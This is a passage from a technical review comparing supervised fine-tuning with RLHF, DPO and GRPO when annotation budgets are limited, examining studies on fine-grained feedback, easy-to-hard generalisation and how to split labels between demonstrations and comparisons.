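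Mukobi and colleagues also compared SuperHF with a baseline that used no reward model. They fine-tuned LLaMA directly on the preferred answers from 49,516 of the comparisons collected for the reward models. When GPT-4 judged the answers, SuperHF had the highest overall rating of eight models but lost to this baseline head to head. The pairwise results were circular, since the baseline lost to a third model, Alpaca, which lost to SuperHF. The comparison also wasn't perfectly fair, because SuperHF had learnt from the 12,379 demonstrations as well. Even so, a developer with tens of thousands of preferred answers should try fine-tuning on them before building anything more elaborate.

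## SFT and RLHF compared when some prompts have no demonstration

Instead of using reinforcement learning, the company with 1,000 answered questions could pay its staff to answer the other 9,000. It could then run SFT on the complete set, which is the full-annotation baseline, without relying on a reward model. It needs to know whether cheaper labels and a reinforcement step can match that baseline. Several experiments from 2023 and 2024 bear on this. Their models are generations old, so the scores are out of date, but most of the problems in their designs would come up again with any model.

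### Marking errors instead of writing answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the company's choice in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in a short paragraph, using supplied Wikipedia passages. The ASQA dataset already had a human answer of about 65 words to each question, so the team could hide most of these and bring them back later for comparison.

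The training set had 3,853 questions. The team fine-tuned T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, on human answers to 1,000 of them. This model then answered the remaining 2,853 questions. In one task, crowd workers marked the errors in a single model answer: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent phrases, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. In a separate task, they compared four model answers to the same question in pairs. After dropping ties, the team had 14,981 comparisons.

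Wu and colleagues used the comparisons to train an ordinary reward model, and called the resulting system Preference RLHF. They used the marked errors to train three reward models, for relevance, facts and completeness, which together guided a system called Fine-Grained RLHF. They illustrate the difference with a question about whether water boils quicker at high altitude. Fine-Grained RLHF gives a relevant but false sentence +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for the error, a total of −0.2. It gives a relevant and true sentence +0.8. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer one score, so PPO needs many examples to learn which sentences were responsible for it.

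The full-annotation baseline, SFT-Full, was the same T5-large fine-tuned on all 3,853 human answers. The table gives the automatic scores on 948 test questions, averaged over three training runs. The hours are calculated from the times that Wu and colleagues report. Writing an answer took 15 minutes, a figure from the creators of ASQA, and giving either kind of feedback on one question took about 6 minutes.

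| System | Annotation time | Phrases judged relevant | Sentences judged factual | Completeness score | Word overlap with human answer (ROUGE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 250 hours | 51.3% | 74.9% | −0.053 | 48.96 |
| SFT-Full | 963 hours | 50.8% | 75.6% | 0.044 | 49.63 |
| Preference RLHF | 535 hours | 48.2% | 78.1% | 0.101 | 49.84 |
| Fine-Grained RLHF | 535 hours | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 |

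Both RLHF systems beat SFT-Full on facts, completeness and word overlap, with a little over half the annotation time. But the three fine-grained reward models produced every score except word overlap. Fine-Grained RLHF was trained to score well on those same models, so its high scores from them are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues describe all four systems as similar on word overlap.

People also judged the answers to 200 of the test questions. They found fewer factual errors in Fine-Grained RLHF's answers than in any other system's, including SFT-Full's. Preference RLHF made far fewer factual errors than the initial SFT model, but it produced more irrelevant or repetitive text.

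On completeness, people compared Fine-Grained RLHF with each of the other systems:

| Fine-Grained RLHF against | More complete | Tie | Less complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on 1,000 answers | 23.0% | 65.5% | 11.5% |
| SFT-Full | 22.0% | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| Preference RLHF | 19.5% | 71.0% | 9.5% |

Against SFT-Full, that is 44 wins, 34 losses and 122 ties. If the two systems were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur in about three in ten experiments. The lead over SFT on 1,000 answers, 46 wins to 23, is much harder to attribute to chance. People also compared the overall quality of the two RLHF systems, preferring the fine-grained one 30.5% of the time and the other 24.5%. They made no overall comparison with SFT-Full.

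### A gap too narrow to measure

The share of the gap closed, $G$, is 1 when a partly labelled system matches SFT-Full. For Fine-Grained RLHF and Preference RLHF respectively, $G$ is 1.45 and 1.31 on word overlap, 1.98 and 1.59 on completeness, and 9.6 and 4.6 on facts. $G$ is not meaningful on relevance, because SFT-Full scored below the model trained on 1,000 answers.

The 9.6 for facts mostly reflects how narrow the gap was, since 2,853 extra demonstrations raised factual accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. T5-large seems to have learnt most of what it could from imitating human answers after 1,000 demonstrations.

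$G$ also depends heavily on settings that have nothing to do with the labels. Wu and colleagues varied the weight on the relevance reward and left everything else alone:

| Weight on relevance | Average length | Factual | Completeness | Word overlap | $G$ on word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 75 | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 99 | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 110 | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | −0.36 |

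With the same human labels, the reinforcement step either beat full annotation or did worse than no reinforcement, depending on the value of one number between 0.2 and 0.4. The team chose 0.3 because all three rewards rose during training at that value. When they removed the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages. On the development questions, the average length rose from 97 to 179 and word overlap fell from 43.1 to 38.5. Giving SFT more demonstrations carries no comparable risk, though it may bring little benefit.

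Surprisingly, Preference RLHF reduced factual errors even though the ordinary reward model agreed with people on only 57.2% of held-out comparisons. In the two-answer example, a reward model this weak would raise the share of good answers from 50% to 53.6% in one round, so small gains can add up over many updates. Factual errors may also have been easier for the reward model to detect than the other faults that swayed the workers. The completeness model, which had a narrower task, picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time.

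### Would the result survive a fairer comparison?

The most obvious inequality is annotation time, and correcting for it favours RLHF. In the 535 hours spent on the RLHF systems, annotators could have written about 2,140 answers. A model fine-tuned on that many should score between SFT and SFT-Full, and RLHF already does better than SFT-Full on facts.

The feedback was less independent of the human answers than the table suggests. Workers saw the human-written answer to each question while they looked for errors. Wu and colleagues showed it to them so that they would interpret the question as the ASQA writers had, and say the method doesn't need it in practice. Workers might have taken longer without it, but they would have had to take two and a half times as long to eliminate the time saving, so there would probably still have been one. The completeness judgements are more doubtful, because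 the instructions had workers use the human answer to decide which background information mattered, whereas they had to check facts against the passages alone.

SFT-Full was also at a disadvantage on factual accuracy. The ASQA writers might have worked from different passages, according to the instructions given to workers. A model that imitates their answers can therefore learn to add details that its own passages don't support, which the workers would mark as unverifiable. New human answers written only from the supplied passages might have made SFT-Full more accurate, and the experiment can't show how much of the RLHF lead would then remain.

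The experiment also left out SFT on the 1,000 human answers plus corrected answers, a baseline that would have used the same labour as Fine-Grained RLHF. Besides marking errors, the workers rewrote each answer to correct them. These rewrites helped to train the completeness reward model, but none of the four systems learnt by imitating them. A developer would most want to see this baseline because it would show whether the gain came from reinforcement learning or simply from having people look at the model's mistakes.

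The finding on factual errors is the most likely to hold up, because it appears in human judgements, in both RLHF systems and against both SFT models. It concerns prompts without demonstrations, but these were still labelled, since each of the 3,853 questions had either a human answer or human feedback.

### Labels for easy problems only

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) left more than half of their training questions unlabelled. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. Problems at levels 1 to 3 came with worked solutions and correct answers, while those at levels 4 and 5 had neither. This split was meant to imitate a situation in which people can solve the easier problems but not the harder ones.

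To extend the labels from easy problems to hard ones, the team trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the solution as a whole. A step such as dividing both sides of an equation by 180 looks much the same in an easy problem as in a hard one, so a model that scores steps may generalise to hard problems even if a model that scores whole solutions would not.

In one example from Sun and colleagues, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway, and the problem asks how long the hallway is. The correct answer is 10 metres. Sampled many times, a model answered 36 metres in 139 solutions and 10 metres in 99, so 36 would win a simple vote. A reward model trained on easy problems gave low scores to the steps that mixed up hours and seconds. Weighting each solution's vote by its score gave totals of 11.3 for 36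 metres and 23.7 for 10 metres. Sun and colleagues picked this example to make a point, but weighted voting also beat simple voting across their test problems, and by more on the hard ones.

They then used reward models of this kind in reinforcement learning with Llemma-7B, an open language model for mathematics. The reward for hard questions came from the process reward model alone, while the reward for easy questions could also include a check of the final answer. The results below are for 500 test problems, using MetaMath, the better of their two sets of demonstrations. Every run except SFT on all levels started from the model fine-tuned on easy problems.

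| Training | Labels on hard questions | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on easy problems | not used | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| SFT on all levels | demonstrations | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |
| PPO on easy questions, checking answers | not used | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all questions, checking answers | correct answers | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
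| PPO on all questions, with the process reward model | none | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Repeated DPO on easy questions, with the process reward model | not used | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Repeated DPO on all questions, with the process reward model | none | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

Repeated DPO resembles the online DPO of Swamy and colleagues, with up to five rounds of fresh solutions.

PPO with the process reward model beat SFT trained on all levels by 2.6 percentage points, or 13 problems out of 500. $G$ is 2.0 if SFT on easy problems scores 28.8%. Elsewhere the paper gives that score as 30.0%, which would raise $G$ to 2.9. Sun and colleagues decided not to report a share like $G$ because models trained only on easy problems sometimes beat those trained on the full range.

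The method is meant to improve performance on hard problems, but the gain there was tiny. Judging from the percentages, the test contained 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones. SFT on easy problems solved 39 of the hard ones, and PPO with the process reward model solved 42. The number of easy problems solved rose from 105 to 128. Easy problems, the kind that already had labels, therefore accounted for 23 of the 26 additional problems solved.

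Training on demonstrations of hard problems didn't help models solve hard problems either. The model fine-tuned on all levels solved 36 of them, and a model fine-tuned only on hard problems solved 40. With 262 problems and a success rate near 15%, each score has a standard error of about two percentage points, or six problems, so none of these models is clearly better than the others at hard problems. Because full annotation helps so little on these problems, outperforming a fully annotated model on them is not a strong result.

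### Did the unlabelled questions contribute anything?

The two best runs in the table have identical scores, and one of them was trained without any hard questions, so it is difficult to attribute the result to the unlabelled questions.

PPO scored higher when trained on all questions with the process reward model (34.0%) than on easy questions with answer checking (32.2%). But the two runs differ in both questions and reward. A process reward also gives more detailed guidance on easy questions, and Sun and colleagues report no PPO run that used it on easy questions alone. The nine extra problems solved, seven of them easy, could be due to the better reward.

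With repeated DPO, the team did vary the questions while keeping the process reward model. Adding hard questions lowered the score from 34.0% to 29.2%, and the number of hard problems solved fell from 42 to 28. Taken at face value, these results show that unlabelled prompts made the model worse, but the description of the method leaves some doubt about what happened. According to the paper, two solutions became a training pair only if their scores differed by more than 1. The process score runs from 0 to 1, and a hard question without a known answer has no other source of reward, so hard questions would yield no pairs under this rule. The team must have treated them differently, but the paper doesn't explain how.

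PPO's lead over SFT was larger with the other set of demonstrations, PRM800K, where people had marked individual steps as right or wrong. SFT scored 19.8% when trained on easy problems and 20.6% when trained on all levels. PPO scored 27.4% when trained on easy problems with no reward model, and 29.4% when trained on all levels with the process reward model. The second PPO result beats SFT on all levels by 44 problems, which is too many to be chance. But the demonstrations were poor. An early version of GPT-4 without chat training wrote them, and Sun and colleagues suspect that the model learned little more than the format from them. They also observe that PPO changed the model's style drastically, and suggest that it worked so well here because it started from a weak SFT model.

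This study can't compare human annotation time, because language models wrote the demonstrations in both sets and, in the MetaMath runs, a program estimated the step labels from final answers. The team also chose when to stop each reinforcement run by testing it on 500 validation problems from all five levels, which requires correct answers to hard problems. A project without those answers would need another stopping rule, and might lose more than the three extra hard problems that PPO gained.

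The table lacks a baseline that uses SFT on all levels followed by reinforcement learning, because every reinforcement learning run in it started from the model trained on easy problems. Sun and colleagues quote 33.0% for an earlier reinforcement learning system trained with labels at every level, but that figure comes from another paper, and it differs from 34.0% by only five problems. Reinforcement learning would probably still beat plain SFT in a fairer test, since it does so with both sets of demonstrations. The claim that labels on easy problems are better than labels on all problems probably wouldn't hold in that test.

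Model size could also matter. The reinforcement runs used only the 7-billion-parameter model. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 34-billion-parameter version on MetaMath, it scored 32.2% after training on only the easy problems and 35.4% after training on all levels, a wider gap than the smaller model showed. The larger model seems to have benefited more from the additional demonstrations, which would make full SFT harder to beat.

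They also used a reward model trained on easy problems to evaluate programming solutions, without reinforcement learning. A 34-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on introductory problems wrote 16 programs for each test problem, and the reward model chose one. This solved 13.0% of the problems, against 7.8% for a model fine-tuned on problems of all levels, but the second model had only one attempt at each problem. On the 100 hardest problems, the first method solved three and the second solved two.

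### When more demonstrations stop helping

In both studies, adding the missing demonstrations barely improved the SFT model. The same happened with general instructions in *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a benchmark of methods for learning from feedback. Fine-tuning LLaMA on 10,000 demonstrations raised its win rate with human judges from 7% to 44%. Going from 10,000 to 52,000 demonstrations brought little or no further gain, whereas PPO raised the win rate to 55%. Most of the total improvement therefore came from the first 10,000 demonstrations. PPO also used comparisons, so this is not a test at equal cost.

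In these experiments, RLHF helped once more demonstrations had more or less stopped helping, so the results don't show that it can make up for a shortage of demonstrations. SFT on the full set might be far better than SFT on a part if, for example, a company's 9,000 unanswered questions cover products missing from the first 1,000. The experiments provide little evidence about whether a reinforcement step would close the gap in such a case.

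Meta ran into the same limit while building Llama 2-Chat. *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team began with public instruction data, then got notably better results by setting aside millions of these examples and using a few thousand higher-quality ones from its own annotators. The team stopped collecting demonstrations at 27,540. It had compared human answers with samples from the SFT model on 180 examples and found, to its surprise, that the model's answers were "often competitive". It concluded that annotators' time would be better spent on comparisons and shifted their work accordingly.

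A little mathematics shows why such a finding matters. For any prompt $x$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=0$$

because the probabilities of all answers must always add up to 1. If human answers followed exactly the same distribution as the model's own, the SFT updates would cancel out on average and the model would learn nothing from them. Comparing two of the model's answers can still teach it something if one is better than the other. Answers of equal quality need not follow the same distribution, of course. A human answer may contain a fact that the model never produces, and in that case a demonstration is still worth having.

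Meta then collected 1,418,091 comparisons, about 51 for every demonstration. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model and said how much better the chosen one was. The helpfulness reward model scored the chosen answer higher in 80.7% of the pairs where annotators rated it significantly better, but in only 54.7% of those where they rated the difference negligible. Its accuracy was still rising as Meta collected more comparisons.

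Many on Meta's team initially preferred demonstrations, because each one carries more information than a comparison, and they knew reinforcement learning mainly for being unstable. Touvron and colleagues came to think that comparisons had two advantages. Annotators differ a lot in how well they write, and SFT imitates their careless answers along with the good ones. They are probably more consistent when they choose between two answers. People can also recognise an answer that is better than any they could have written. Both explanations are plausible, but Meta didn't test either by spending the same money on more demonstrations.

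Llama 2-Chat is also not an example of RLHF with few labels, because the team gathered new comparisons every week to keep the reward model accurate as the language model's answers changed. The check on 180 examples was informal, and "often competitive" could cover a wide range of success rates. By then, the model had already learnt from far more demonstrations than most companies will write.

The company can repeat the check more carefully with little extra work. It could keep 200 of its 1,000 answered questions out of training and ask staff to compare the SFT model's answers with the human ones, without telling them which is which. If staff usually prefer the human answers, the model would probably still improve with more of them to train on.

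## Dividing a fixed annotation budget between demonstrations and comparisons

Meta stopped buying demonstrations for Llama 2-Chat after an informal check of 180 answers and spent its money on comparisons instead. A company with a small budget has to make this decision much earlier. If it can pay for $B$ labels and makes a fraction $r$ of them demonstrations, SFT uses those $rB$ demonstrations and a later training step uses the other $(1-r)B$ labels, which are comparisons. With 1,000 labels and $r=0.25$, that means 250 demonstrations and 750 comparisons.

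### Five ways to split up to 20,000 labels

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) looked for the best split with more than 1,000 training runs. The runs started from base models (pretrained but not fine-tuned), mainly Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 labels. The share used for SFT, $r$, was 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 or 0, and the rest went to DPO. The paper counted a demonstration and a comparison as one label each and assumed that prompts were free.

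| Task | Demonstrations | Comparisons | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | Reddit summaries | human choices between summaries | win rate against a reference summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | highest-rated answers | highest-rated against lowest-rated answers | win rate against a reference answer, judged by GPT-4o |
| Following instructions | answers from the Tülu 3 collection | pairs from the same collection | accuracy on IFEval, a set of prompts with checkable instructions |
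| School mathematics | GPT-4o's solutions | a small model's solutions, scored by GPT-4o | accuracy on GSM8K, a set of word problems |

With fewer than about 1,000 labels, pure SFT did best. With larger budgets, the best splits had more comparisons than demonstrations, often three to one. Replacing DPO with KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad, gave a similar pattern. In mathematics, though, even the best split was only modestly better than pure SFT.

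On summaries, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 labels with $r=0.25$ did about as well as 20,000 labels with $r=0.75$. The smaller set contained 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 comparisons, while the larger one contained 15,000 and 5,000. Since the larger set had more labels of both kinds, its additional 13,750 demonstrations must have achieved very little. Wu and colleagues and *AlpacaFarm* also found that additional demonstrations eventually stop helping. A further reason to expect this in mathematics is that GSM8K has only about 7,500 training questions, so a set of 15,000 demonstrations has to include several solutions to the same question. The comparison is a good argument against buying demonstrations long after they have stopped helping, but it doesn't show that 25% is a special ratio.

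The result for small budgets may depend partly on the training settings. Raghavendra and colleagues report making two passes over the data and using one learning rate for each method. DPO's rate was a tenth of SFT's, and a lower rate is normal for DPO. But with batches of 16, 1,000 demonstrations give 125 SFT updates, while 250 demonstrations and 750 comparisons give about 31 SFT updates and 94 much smaller DPO updates. More passes over the comparisons might have narrowed the gap, at some risk of overfitting.

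Even when SFT wins, a few labels can be worse than none. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained Qwen2.5 7B on human comparisons of Reddit summaries, first with SFT on the preferred summaries and then with DPO on the pairs. The untrained model's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time. With 230 comparisons, the rate fell to 20%. It took about 6,000 to get back to the starting level, and with 12,000 the rate reached 53%. Each run included both steps, so the experiment can't show which one caused the drop. It does show that the untrained model should be one of the baselines, especially if it can already do the task.

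### The cold start in mathematics

When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on base models, the smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter Llama got better at summarizing and following instructions once it had enough comparisons, but improved only modestly at mathematics. SFT consistently improved results at every model size.

The team then tested how much SFT was needed to fix this. They trained the 8B Llama model on 10,000 labels, of which 1,000, 100 or none were demonstrations. In mathematics, using under 10% of the budget for demonstrations produced a reported gain of 15–20% on GSM8K, though the paper doesn't make clear whether this means percentage points. Instruction following improved more gradually as the share of demonstrations rose.

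To find out what had changed, the team read 50 answers to GSM8K test questions and checked whether each was correct, contained multi-step reasoning, and followed the exact format in the instructions. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the prompt asked for numbered steps. DPO alone produced some reasoning but didn't teach the exact format or improve accuracy much.

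One question is about a pair of boots that costs five dollars more than two pairs of heels combined. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The table gives each model's answer to this question and the average length of its answers to all 50 questions.

| Training | Average length in characters | Answer to the boots question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 289 | $200, with no working |
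| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 | $94, in the right format but with the $5 subtracted |
| 10,000 comparisons | 568 | numbered lines that repeat themselves and reach no answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 comparisons | 446 | $104, in the right format |

The training solutions averaged 457 characters, so the model trained only on comparisons had learnt to write longer solutions than its examples without learning to solve the problem. In a blog post about the experiments, Raghavendra argues that each comparison provides a weak signal. If SFT has already taught the model to reason in steps, the comparisons can improve its accuracy instead of its style.

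The factor $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ in the formula behind DPO gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a base model writes a step-by-step solution once in 10,000 attempts and a short answer otherwise, and that step-by-step solutions earn a reward 0.5 higher. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of a step-by-step solution rise by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, so the model still writes one only about 1.5% of the time. If SFT has already raised the starting rate to 50%, the same reward difference raises it to over 99%.

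A lower $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the base model. In the invented example, $\beta=0.05$ would raise the 1.5% to about 69%. Raghavendra and colleagues found that lowering $\beta$ helped when they ran DPO on the base model, with both 1,000 and 10,000 comparisons. But the gain in mathematics was slight, so the penalty may be only part of the problem.

The comparisons may also be part of the reason. The team took the solutions from a Llama model that had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics demonstrations, and GPT-4o scored them for correctness and format. Both solutions in a pair probably often had the right format but differed in correctness. DPO learns from the difference between two answers, so these pairs would teach the base model little about the format they shared. The solutions were also much closer to what the fine-tuned model would write than to what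 the base model would. Comparisons of the base model's own drafts might have worked better, although few of those drafts would have been good.

A company can avoid much of this problem by starting from a freely available model that already follows instructions. The model would then have less to learn about format from the first demonstrations, so pure SFT might lose its advantage at budgets below 1,000 labels. The experiments don't show whether this happens, because they all started from base models.

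### How exact does the split need to be?

Testing several splits on a large model is expensive, so it would be useful to know how much a poor choice costs. Wang, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs*, studied this with the same four tasks and mostly the same data. Instead of looking for one best ratio, they define a near-optimal region:

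$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(N,B)=\Big\{r\in[0,1]:\ P(N,r,B)\ \ge\ (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'}P(N,r',B)\Big\}$$

Here $P(N,r,B)$ is the score of a model of size $N$ after training with ratio $r$ and budget $B$, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Suppose a model scores 40, 66, 70, 68 and 60 at $r=0$, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. With a 10% tolerance, scores of at least 63 qualify, so the region runs from $r=0.25$ to $r=0.75$ and has width 0.5. With a 2% tolerance, only $r=0.5$ qualifies, so the width is 0.

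For Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the region covered 55% to 75% of the possible ratios on most tasks at a 10% tolerance. These figures are averages over several budgets, because a single test of five ratios can only give a width of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Adding four intermediate ratios gave similar results on the two tasks where the team tried this.

The result is reassuring only if a score 10% below the best is acceptable. In the easy-to-hard experiment of Sun and colleagues, the best run solved 34.0% of the problems. With a 10% tolerance, any run above 30.6% would be acceptable, including SFT on all levels, which solved 31.4%. Distinguishing SFT from reinforcement learning in that experiment requires a much stricter tolerance.

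For helpfulness, a percentage tolerance makes even less sense, because the score comes from a reward model and its zero point is arbitrary. Qwen2.5 7B scored about 2.0 before any training and about 2.3 after training with the larger budgets. The untrained model therefore had 87% of the later score, just short of the 90% that counts as "near-optimal" at a 10% tolerance. Adding 10 to every reward would raise that figure to 98%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the wide region for this model may only mean that no split improved it much.

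They also found that the region generally gets wider as models get larger. This is partly because the tolerance is relative to each model's best accuracy. If a small model's best accuracy is 20%, a 10% tolerance allows a loss of two percentage points, while a large model with a best accuracy of 80% can lose eight. So a larger model can have a wider region even if it is just as sensitive to the split.

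As a check, part of the analysis was repeated with a fixed margin based on the smallest model's best score. The Qwen results on mathematics and instructions stayed much the same. But the trend reversed for Llama on mathematics, where the 8B model had only one acceptable ratio. Larger models therefore don't always leave more room for error in absolute terms.

The main analysis leaves out budgets below 5,000 labels because scores there were noisy and sometimes fell as the budget rose. When the team included budgets from 1,000 upwards, the trends were still visible but weaker, especially for instruction following. A company with 1,000 labels therefore can't assume it has the same freedom to choose how to split them. Wang and colleagues expect SFT to be the better choice at that scale and suggest testing the splits directly.

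### Finding the split with a small model

For larger budgets, Wang and colleagues recommend testing five ratios on the smallest model in a family, then using the midpoint of its near-optimal region for the larger model. Across the four tasks and two model families, this gave an acceptable ratio in 94.3% of cases at a 5% tolerance and 97.1% at a 10% tolerance. The larger models tested had at most 8 billion parameters.

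Splitting the budget evenly is simpler, but it did much worse in some cases. The table gives the share of cases in which each method chose an acceptable ratio.

| Task and model family | Tolerance | Small-model test | Always $r=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, Llama | 5% | 95% | 20% |
| Instructions, Llama | 5% | 95% | 40% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 | 5% | 90% | 60% |
| Helpfulness, Llama | 10% | 100% | 70% |
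| Instructions, Llama | 10% | 95% | 70% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 | 10% | 100% | 100% |

The team estimates that testing five ratios on a 1B model with 10,000 labels costs about $2.10 in computing, the same as training an 8B model once. This estimate excludes the cost of the labels. Testing $r=1$ takes 10,000 demonstrations and testing $r=0$ takes 10,000 comparisons, so a company would have to buy 20,000 labels to learn how to divide a budget of 10,000. Having bought them, it would have little reason to use only half.

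The method is more useful to someone who already has labels for a similar task or can use a model to generate cheap ones for the test. Both options assume that the best ratio carries over between sets of labels, but the experiments tested only whether it carries over between model sizes.

### What the labels cost

Demonstrations and comparisons rarely cost the same. Raghavendra and colleagues put a human demonstration at $0.50 to $1.00, citing *Dynabench* (2021), and a human comparison at $0.67, the price Lee and colleagues reported paying in 2024. Their own mathematics labels, made with GPT-4o, were far cheaper. Banerjee and colleagues estimate $1.30 for a human comparison, based on what an earlier project paid people to try to provoke harmful answers from a model. They also calculate the cost of having open models write a conversation with two possible replies and choose the better one.

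| Label | Made by | Price | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | people | $0.50–1.00 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison | people | $0.67 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison | people | $1.30 | Banerjee and colleagues |
| Demonstration | GPT-4o | $0.0023 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison | GPT-4o | $0.0011 | Raghavendra and colleagues |
| Comparison, including the text | open models | $0.010–0.019 | Banerjee and colleagues |

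Human prices are too rough to settle how much a demonstration costs relative to a comparison. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that it costs one to two times as much, but their figures give about 0.75 to 1.5 times. At the $1.30 estimate for a comparison, a demonstration would be cheaper. The demonstration price is especially doubtful because it comes from *Dynabench*, a platform for building language benchmarks, whose examples may take much less work than a full answer to a customer. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, writing an answer took 15 minutes, so $1.00 an answer would be a wage of $4 an hour. Their times suggest that a demonstration costs about 2.5 times as much as a comparison.

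Suppose the company has $6,700 and comparisons cost $0.67 each. If demonstrations cost the same, it can buy 10,000 labels of either kind. If demonstrations cost twice as much, $1.34 each, the same money buys half as many of them. Each cell below gives the number of demonstrations, then the number of comparisons.

| Share of money spent on demonstrations | Equal prices (1:1) | Demonstrations cost double (2:1) |
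|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 + 0 | 5,000 + 0 |
| 75% | 7,500 + 2,500 | 3,750 + 2,500 |
| 50% | 5,000 + 5,000 | 2,500 + 5,000 |
| 25% | 2,500 + 7,500 | 1,250 + 7,500 |
| 0% | 0 + 10,000 | 0 + 10,000 |

When a demonstration costs twice as much as a comparison, a quarter of the budget buys 1,250 demonstrations, more than the 1,000 that were enough for DPO to work on mathematics. Spending 25% on demonstrations is therefore reasonable at either price. With only $670, every number in the table shrinks by a factor of ten, so a quarter of the budget buys 250 demonstrations at equal prices and 125 at double the price, which is a much riskier start for a base model.

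Raghavendra and colleagues simulated price ratios from 10:1 to 1:5 for mathematics and instruction following. After some initial SFT, spending more on comparisons was usually better, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper. Wang and colleagues found that the range of near-optimal budget splits generally widened as demonstrations became more expensive, up to ten times the price of comparisons.

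They also tried a budget measured in computing time, where one comparison counts as about two demonstrations because DPO takes two to three times as long per example as SFT. On mathematics, the 1B model then had only one acceptable split, even at a 10% tolerance. The wide range of acceptable splits therefore depends on a comparison using no more of the budget than a demonstration.

The company may not have to choose between demonstrations and comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues used each comparison twice, first for SFT on the preferred answer and then for DPO on the pair. This way, $6,700 buys 10,000 comparisons that also supply 10,000 answers to imitate, although the quality of those answers depends on who or what wrote them. Raghavendra and colleagues used different prompts for SFT and DPO because reusing prompts had worsened results in early experiments. Neither paper compares the two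 approaches on the same labels.

A label's price depends far more on whether a person or a model produces it than on whether it is a demonstration or a comparison. A human comparison costs $0.67, and one from GPT-4o costs about one six-hundredth of that, so the company could buy 10,000 GPT-4o comparisons for $11. Machine labels may or may not be good enough, but at these prices the split between demonstrations and comparisons hardly affects the bill.

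### What happens to the unlabelled prompts?

At small budgets, pure SFT beat DPO, but neither method learns anything from prompts without labels, so none of these experiments shows how to use the company's 9,000 unanswered questions.

With the same budget, an RLHF run could instead use 250 demonstrations for SFT, train a reward model on 750 comparisons, and then run reinforcement learning on all 10,000 questions. DPO losing at 1,000 labels doesn't show that this run would also lose, though it might, since a reward model trained on 750 comparisons could easily be too inaccurate. Raghavendra and colleagues chose offline methods because they are simpler and make the training data identical across runs, and left reinforcement learning with a reward model to later work.

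The cold-start result is more likely to carry over, because a model that rarely writes a good solution gives a reward model little to choose from, as the two-answer example showed. The share of demonstrations needed could still differ a lot, because the reinforcement step would score the model's own attempts instead of pairs written by another model.

Some variants of DPO can use unlabelled data. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proposes HyPO, which trains on labelled pairs with the usual DPO loss but also samples answers from the current model. It uses these samples to estimate how far the model has moved from the reference model, and penalises that movement. The samples need no labels, so a developer could in principle draw them for unlabelled prompts too. They can help keep training stable, but they don't show which answers people would prefer.

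Wang and colleagues come closer to testing RLHF by using GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an on-policy method. The model writes four answers to each prompt, and training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, as in the kettle example. GRPO also divides the results by their standard deviation. In the kettle example, the standard deviation is about 0.68, so the four answers would get weights of roughly +1.5, +0.3, −0.6 and −1.2.

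On the Llama models, the near-optimal region again widened with the tolerance, and it carried over from small to large models more reliably than the single best ratio did. The results fluctuated more than with DPO, particularly for helpfulness. The budget still counts every GRPO prompt as a paid label. That is fair for mathematics and summaries, where the reward depends on a known answer or a reference summary, but it makes little sense for helpfulness, where an existing public reward model supplies the reward and a new prompt costs almost nothing. A developer could then spend the whole budget on demonstrations and still use as many prompts as it wanted in the reinforcement step.

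The GRPO runs are also weak evidence of better answers, because the team used the same helpfulness reward model for training and testing. A model that learnt to exploit it would also get a higher test score.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the most direct evidence on unlabelled prompts. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model that had already been through SFT, with PPO and with DPO, using the same comparisons and prompts for both. PPO beat DPO on all five datasets they tried, by an average of 0.7 points across a broad set of tests. It was better at reasoning, coding and safety, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

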